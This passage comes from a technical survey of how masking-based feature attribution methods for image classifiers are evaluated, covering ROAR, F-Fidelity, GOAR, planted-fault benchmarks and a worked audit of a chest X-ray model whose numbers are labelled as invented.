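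Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. Before any blurring, total variation explained between 82% and 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy among attribution methods, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed. The high scores of ROAR's original winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, may therefore come partly from smoothness. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. The comparison with random pixels couldn't reveal the effect of smoothness, because random pixels are highly scattered. A fairer control would use random blobs as smooth as the attribution.

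The data processing inequality doesn't prove that blurring makes an attribution worse. ROAR uses only the ranking of the pixels, and blurring can remove noise that obscures a useful ranking. For example, if a map marks a dog's head with a speckled pattern, the blurred version may better identify the head as a region. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality doesn't determine which of the two resulting masks contains more information about the model.

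Blurring also gave mixed results for Grad-CAM, a method whose maps are already coarse because it computes them from a late layer of the network. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation along with ROAR and ROAD scores, and they don't advise against using either test. Their experiments cover only images, so the bias may take a different form in text or tables.

### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) still retrains the model, but without using the attributions. It fine-tunes one copy on inputs with random parts missing and uses that copy to grade every attribution method. Since the training masks are random, the copy can't learn to associate a mask's shape with a class.

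The test also limits how much it removes at once. If fine-tuning removed at most 100 of 1,000 pixels, the test never removes more than 100 at once. To grade an attribution's 500 highest-ranked pixels, it repeatedly removes a random 100 of them and averages the loss of accuracy. This keeps the number of missing pixels within the range used to fine-tune the copy, although they may still be more clustered than in training.

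To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues started with a reasonable attribution and replaced increasing shares of it with noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it removed the most relevant features first. A score of 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. "Plain removal" uses the original model, and R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes random parts of the selection without fine-tuning.

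| Data and starting attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows, so much of the improvement came from removing random parts of the selection rather than from fine-tuning. All four tests recovered the correct order for these images when they removed the least relevant features first. This removal order was the harder one on Boiler, a set of sensor recordings for detecting mechanical faults, where F-Fidelity reached 0.86 compared with 0.22 for plain removal.

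It made little difference for text, because plain removal already ranked the noisy versions almost perfectly on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring a model's accuracy with random parts of the input missing, and using the simpler test if accuracy holds up.

They also prove that, under idealised conditions, F-Fidelity can estimate how many features matter. Suppose the features fall into groups whose members have equal influence, and the attribution ranks them correctly. The score rises as the selection grows to include all of the most influential group. Once the selection is larger than that group and large enough for the removal limit to apply, adding more of the weaker features lowers the score.

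This check of the tests does not resolve the problem of blurring. Adding noise makes a map both less accurate and less smooth, so a test that simply gave smoother maps higher scores could also rank the maps correctly. A better check would make a map less accurate without changing its smoothness, for example by moving a smooth patch to the wrong place.

Smoothness is not the only influence on ROAR's rankings, since ROAR ranked noisier Grad-CAM maps above smoother ones on CIFAR-100. Leakage through the mask could explain this result. A smooth Grad-CAM mask may outline an object that the retrained model can recognise, and noise would break up the outline.

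F-Fidelity is also less direct than ROAD because it grades the attribution on a fine-tuned copy of the model. The copy learns from the correct labels, so it may stop making the mistake someone is trying to diagnose. Comparing the copy with the original on complete inputs would show whether their predictions differ, but not whether they rely on different features.

### GOAR

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing pixels at all, for two reasons. (Seo also worked on the blurring critique.)

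The first is that the result depends on how the data is described. Suppose two pictures differ by the same amount in each of 100 pixels. ROAR has to remove all 100 pixels to stop a model from telling the pictures apart. If the pictures were instead described by their average brightness and 99 other numbers for the remaining detail, removing the average would be enough.

The second is that ROAR either keeps a pixel or removes it entirely. Suppose two pictures differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another, and hardly at all in a third. One attribution gives these pixels scores of (1, 2, 0), which match the differences, while another gives (2, 1, 0). Accuracy drops only after ROAR has removed both of the first two pixels, so ROAR rates the two attributions equally.

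GOAR changes each input gradually in the direction of its attribution:

1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution from the input, $\tilde{x} = x - \lambda v$, where $v$ is the attribution and $\lambda$ sets the strength.
2. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model to remove it, which brings the result back towards realistic inputs.
3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Count every example that the new model has misclassified at any strength so far.

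The count is cumulative because the classes can become separable again. If GOAR moves two groups of points towards each other, they mix and then pass through to opposite sides. Without the diffusion step, the new model learned to recognise traces of the subtracted attribution, and every attribution method scored worse than random.

Park and colleagues first tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, where they knew which direction separated the two classes. They added increasing amounts of noise to that direction. GOAR gave better scores to the less noisy versions, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result for all of them.

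They also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares attributions with the known workings of simple models. One of its measures is the share of top-ranked features that an attribution has in common with the simple model. The table shows how closely each test's scores correlated with this measure:

| Data set | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
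| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

The negative numbers mean that ROAR and EVAL-X tended to give better scores to attributions that matched the simple model less well.

These checks suit GOAR, however, because it treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the input, which is what a gradient is. In the artificial data, the gradient points in the direction that separates the classes. For a logistic regression, one of the simple models OpenXAI uses, the gradient is proportional to the coefficients that count as the truth. A Shapley value doesn't give a direction. If a dog's dark snout has a Shapley value of 0.5, the snout supports the prediction, but the value doesn't show whether making it darker or lighter would weaken that support, and subtracting the value always makes it darker.

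GOAR therefore can't replace the other tests when the question is which pixels matter. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable for that purpose, but maintain that such tests can't distinguish between attributions that select the same pixels. GOAR also requires retraining and a diffusion model. The diffusion model took three to four minutes to process all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor. It may also fail to remove broad, smooth traces of an attribution, which blurred maps could leave.

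### Conflicting results

The tests rank even well-known attribution methods differently. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR experiments, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did best, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. In Park and colleagues' GOAR experiments, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

Some of this disagreement could come from the different networks and data sets, but Rong and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed only how the removed pixels were filled in. They compared four methods based on integrated gradients by removing the most relevant pixels first and retraining. The SmoothGrad version came last when the fill was the average colour but first with noisy linear imputation, where the squared and VarGrad versions came third and fourth.

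To decide which ranking is right, researchers need to know what the model relies on. A removal test can't establish this, so they test attribution methods on models with planted faults.

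## How should a masking-based debugging tool be audited?

An audit should first test the tool on models with known faults, then check that its results hold when the fill, random seed or mask position changes, and finally confirm each diagnosis on real, unmasked inputs. Known faults come first because auditors can compare the tool's diagnosis with the correct one.

### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers and tested whether attributions revealed them. In one test, they trained a network on images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified scenes of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. Without that check, they could not have known that an attribution ignoring the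 background was wrong.

The researchers compared each attribution with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background, using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical ones. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, about the same as most gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners of the original ROAR experiments, scored below 0.08. With a second reference map, VarGrad came first with 0.98. That map weighted the background by the method's own attribution for the same scene without an animal, so the score partly measured each method's consistency with itself. The ranking of the tools depended on how the researchers defined a correct map, even though the fault was known.

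Other faults were harder to find. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the attributions for a mislabelled picture looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods). In another test, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on birds and dogs. LIME's heatmaps resembled those it produced for a network trained on clothing (SSIM of 0.72), but the rank correlation between their pixels was only 0.18. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike but rank the importance of pixels differently, so an auditor should compare rankings numerically and not by eye.

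Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With attribution maps from three gradient-based methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because of wrong labels rather than the attributions. People who can't judge the labels themselves, as with an unfamiliar medical task, might behave differently.

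### Faults that nobody suspects

The testers' task is harder when they don't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this case with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class $c$. To check that a model had learned the cue, they took pictures without it that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to class $c$:

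$$\text{Spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\bigr)$$

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table shows the SSIM between attribution maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the patient's age group:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
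|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal model, untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty against normal model, tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The first row shows that the methods could find a visible tag when the X-ray contained it, but they did much worse with the blurred background. The third row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps were moderately similar even though the normal model did not use the tag.

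Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the methods would not alert someone who had only untagged X-rays. But by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two models. The difference would still be hard to use, because it doesn't identify the tag and engineers rarely have a normal model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

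None of these four methods masks inputs, so the numbers do not carry over to LIME or occlusion. One limitation does carry over. LIME and occlusion cannot show that a missing tag caused an error, because they can only mask what is in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep that contained a red square. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows, and a Grad-CAM map of such a picture could not show that the missing square was the cause.

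In the 2022 study, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers. Those who had not been warned about possible spurious cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the users of TCAV clearly rejected them. Their median rating was 2, compared with 3 for the warned users of SmoothGrad and 4 for people who saw no explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

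### FunnyBirds and its successors

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem of fills by using computer-drawn pictures. Each artificial bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each of the 50 species has its own combination of these parts. To remove a beak, the software draws the same scene again without one. The researchers removed up to five parts at random from half of the training pictures, so the networks were trained on birds with missing beaks too. FunnyBirds has no planted fault, but it provides a measure of each part's importance that does not depend on a grey patch or a generator.

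One of its tests removes each part in turn and compares the drop in the class's logit with the importance that an attribution gave the part. If $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two, the score is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1 + \bar\rho}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation. RISE scored 0.79 on a vision transformer, 0.73 on the convolutional network VGG16 and only 0.56 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.12. Hesse and colleagues did not score LIME on this test because they used its maps only to separate important parts from unimportant ones. LIME did that well, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on their combined measure of completeness. In general, the methods they tested were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

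The reference values come from removing one part at a time, so, like occlusion, they underrate parts that carry the same information. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks need not treat each part separately. Their networks were also trained with parts missing, which makes them unlike most deployed networks.

FunnyBirds is still used, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), and newer benchmarks extend the idea. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) applies it to black-and-white pictures, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations among nine widely used methods. *FunnyNodules* (2025) generates artificial lung nodules, but according to the paper, results on them do not transfer directly to real scans.

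*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks built by hand, so nobody has to infer what the networks learned. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. One test covers inputs for which zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero. A tool that masks inputs with zero would leave that heart rate unchanged and so assign it no importance. The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method, so it can catch programming errors as well as conceptual ones.

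### Pathway rerouting

An audit can also check the model's internal features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* uses "pathway rerouting" for cases where the model gives the expected output on a masked image but uses different internal features than it did for the original prediction. Insertion scores can't detect this because they are computed only from the output.

The paper's measure works on the channels of a late layer, where a channel is the output of one filter across the whole picture:

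1. Run the network on the original picture and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set to zero the channel whose loss lowers this probability most. Repeat until the probability falls below half its original value.
3. Compute the attribution's insertion score normally, and call it $A$.
4. Compute it again with the selected channels set to zero throughout, and call it $A_{-S}$.

The measure is the ratio of the two scores:

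$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

If the insertion score falls from 0.50 to 0.20, $\rho$ is 0.4. A value near 1 means the model's predictions on the masked pictures hardly depended on the channels that supported its original prediction.

The researchers provoked the problem by searching directly for masks with high insertion scores. They then repeated the search with ClipGrad, a rule that blocks any step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original picture. These are the results on ImageNet:

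| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Direct search with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |

The direct search had by far the best insertion scores and the worst values of $\rho$. Setting the same number of randomly chosen channels to zero left the scores almost unchanged, so the number of missing channels does not explain the result. The direct search produced the requested class from a black picture in 94.7% of cases on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% for the version of ClipGrad in the table. Another version had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the class from black pictures in 95.2% of cases, so neither check is sufficient alone.

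$\rho$ is more useful for exposing an extreme failure than for choosing between established tools, whose values are close together. No threshold separates a good value from a bad one. Computing $\rho$ requires access to the network's internals, and setting channels to zero can itself create unnatural internal states. On a vision transformer, a version of $\rho$ that masks tokens gave the direct search a ratio of 0.453, slightly better than the 0.467 of AttnLRP, an ordinary attribution method.

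### Recording the tool's settings

The case audited below is invented, as are all numbers in the rest of this section unless they come from a named source. A convolutional network labels chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "healthy". Some X-rays have the word PORTABLE in one corner because a technician took them at the bedside, where patients tend to be sicker. LIME ranks that corner among the most important regions, so an engineer suspects that the network uses the marker as a shortcut.

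Before testing this, the engineer should write down exactly what the tool computes. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for this purpose:

| Item | Entry for the invented X-ray audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Convolutional network; probability of pneumonia |
| Features and display | 49 squares in a 7 by 7 grid; signed scores, no smoothing |
| Reference | Black pixels |
| Meaning of a missing feature | One fixed fill, one run per mask |
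| Sampling design | LIME's random masks |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores need not add up to the change in output |
| Approximation and randomness | 1,000 masks per X-ray; five random seeds |
| Sanity check | Rankings should change when the network's weights are random |
| Faithfulness or stability | Overlap of the five highest squares across seeds and fills |
| Known failure modes | Unfamiliar fill; visible outline; marker spread over two squares |

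The sanity check is quick and can rule out a tool early. If the ranking stays the same after the engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the ranking doesn't depend on what the network learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement.

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It makes a result reproducible but sets no criteria for passing, and a study could complete it without planting a fault or examining any unmasked cases. The five steps below add those tests.

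### Step 1: Measure class drift under random masks

The engineer hides a random half of the squares in 1,000 X-rays and compares the model's predictions with its predictions for the complete X-rays. Random masks do not target any particular evidence, so a strong shift towards one class suggests that the masks themselves are affecting the output.

| Fill (invented results) | Share labelled "pneumonia" | Predictions changed | KL measure of bias |
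|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| Black | 72% | 46% | 0.374 |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | 34% | 12% | 0.004 |

Masking with black squares fails the audit because it shifts the network's predictions away from "healthy", the more common answer. If the squares only removed information, the predictions would be expected to shift towards "healthy".

If a fill fails this step, the engineer should not interpret attributions made with it. The engineer can try another fill, mask the inputs differently, or recalibrate if the predictions on masked inputs still contain useful information. Here, the engineer switches to the neighbouring average and repeats the test at the other masking levels LIME uses, since a fill can work at one level and fail at another.

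### Step 2: Change the seed and the fill

LIME draws its masks at random, so the engineer first repeats the analysis with the same fill and different seeds. On average, two runs share 4.6 of their five highest-ranked squares, compared with about 0.5 for two random lists. If the overlap were low, LIME would need more masks before it was worth comparing fills.

The engineer then checks that the in-painter has not redrawn the marker, and compares the rankings produced by the neighbouring average, blurring and in-painting. These rankings share 3.9 squares on average, and the marker's square is in the top five for at least 86% of the X-rays with every fill. Rankings made with black squares share only 1.3 squares with the others.

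*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) similarly evaluates attributions by testing them with two kinds of removal, in-painting and texture replacement, that were not used to produce them.

If the rankings change with the fill but not with the seed, the diagnosis depends on what replaced the hidden squares. That doesn't prove one ranking is wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend that auditors check that both analyses explain the same output, use the same features and define absence in the same way, and that sampling error is small, before calling the difference a real disagreement.

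Some instability in attributions comes from the network rather than the tool. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of a picture, and the network misclassified about half of them. An attribution should change when the prediction does. If the engineer also compares attributions for slightly altered X-rays, they should include only copies whose output is nearly the same as the original's.

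### Step 3: Compare with random masks of the same size and shape

Stable rankings can still share an error, such as a reaction to the edges of the hidden square. The engineer therefore hides the marker in 200 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" and compares the result with two controls:

| Region hidden (invented results) | Average fall in probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| The marker's square | 0.29 |
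| A square of the same size at a random position | 0.06 |
| The same corner in X-rays without a marker | 0.02 |

Masking random squares shows how much hiding any square lowers the output. Masking the same corner in X-rays without a marker shows whether hiding that corner affects the output by itself. Both controls use the same fill as the main test. If the tool had highlighted an irregular region, the controls would need masks of the same shape, because a mask's shape also affects the output.

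If masking a random square had also lowered the probability by about 0.29, the engineer would have no evidence that the marker was special. The tool might have ranked the squares badly, or the fill might have hidden a real difference. The engineer would have to return to step 1 to find out which.

### Step 4: Plant a known fault

The first three steps don't show whether the tool can find this type of fault. To test that, the engineer trains two copies of the network, adding a small artificial mark to another corner of some of the training X-rays. For the faulty copy, the mark appears only on pneumonia cases. For the control copy, it appears on a random half of the X-rays in each class, so it carries no information about the diagnosis.

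The engineer then calculates Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score for each copy. It is 0.93 for the faulty copy and 0.04 for the control, which confirms that only the faulty copy relies on the mark. LIME places the mark among its top five squares in 88% of X-rays for the faulty copy and 9% for the control, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The result is different for a second planted fault, in which the engineer slightly blurs the background of all pneumonia cases. The faulty copy learns to use the blur, but LIME's rankings for the faulty copy and its control are almost the same. LIME can therefore support a claim about a visible marker, but its failure to report a subtle difference in image quality is not evidence that the model ignores that difference.

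A tool that misses a planted fault can't be used to rule out similar faults in a model. If it highlights the mark in the control copy, its positive findings are unreliable. Passing shows only that the tool works on networks trained this way, since the copies are not the deployed network and an artificial mark may be easier to find than a real one.

For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar procedure. Researchers insert a word as a shortcut, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the tool ranks it near the top. Lee and colleagues include a test for inserted trigger words in their benchmark.

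### Step 5: Confirm the diagnosis on real, unmasked cases

Real cases are most informative when the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such cases to screen text classifiers. It selects training examples that contain the shortcut cue but whose correct label differs from the cue's usual label, then tests whether the model predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

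For the X-rays, these are healthy patients whose pictures have the marker. The engineer also looks at the reverse case, pneumonia patients without it, because LIME can't highlight a marker that is missing from the picture:

| Real X-rays (invented results) | Number | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with marker | 400 | 112 (28%) |
| Healthy, without marker | 1,600 | 96 (6%) |
| Pneumonia, with marker | 500 | 45 (9%) |
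| Pneumonia, without marker | 200 | 62 (31%) |

The errors follow the marker in both directions. Patients at the bedside may differ in other ways, so the engineer also compares 150 pairs of patients without pneumonia, matched by age, posture and other illnesses. The network wrongly predicts pneumonia for 33 of the patients with a marker (22%) and 12 of those without one (8%).

Even matched pairs can't separate the effect of the marker from that of the portable scanner, which may produce slightly different pictures. Step 3 can, because it hides only the marker, but it uses altered X-rays. Each result makes up for the other's main weakness, so together they are good evidence that the network uses the marker. They would justify removing markers from the training data, retraining the network, and testing it on the same groups of patients.

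If the error rates had been the same with and without the marker, the diagnosis would apply only to masked X-rays, unless there were too few cases to show a difference, as is often the case. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so high average accuracy doesn't rule out that a model relies on them. The engineer may need X-rays from another hospital.

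A dishonest model owner can exploit the difference between masked and real inputs to hide what a model relies on. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) discusses this as a problem for auditors and regulators. An outside auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the tool's output.
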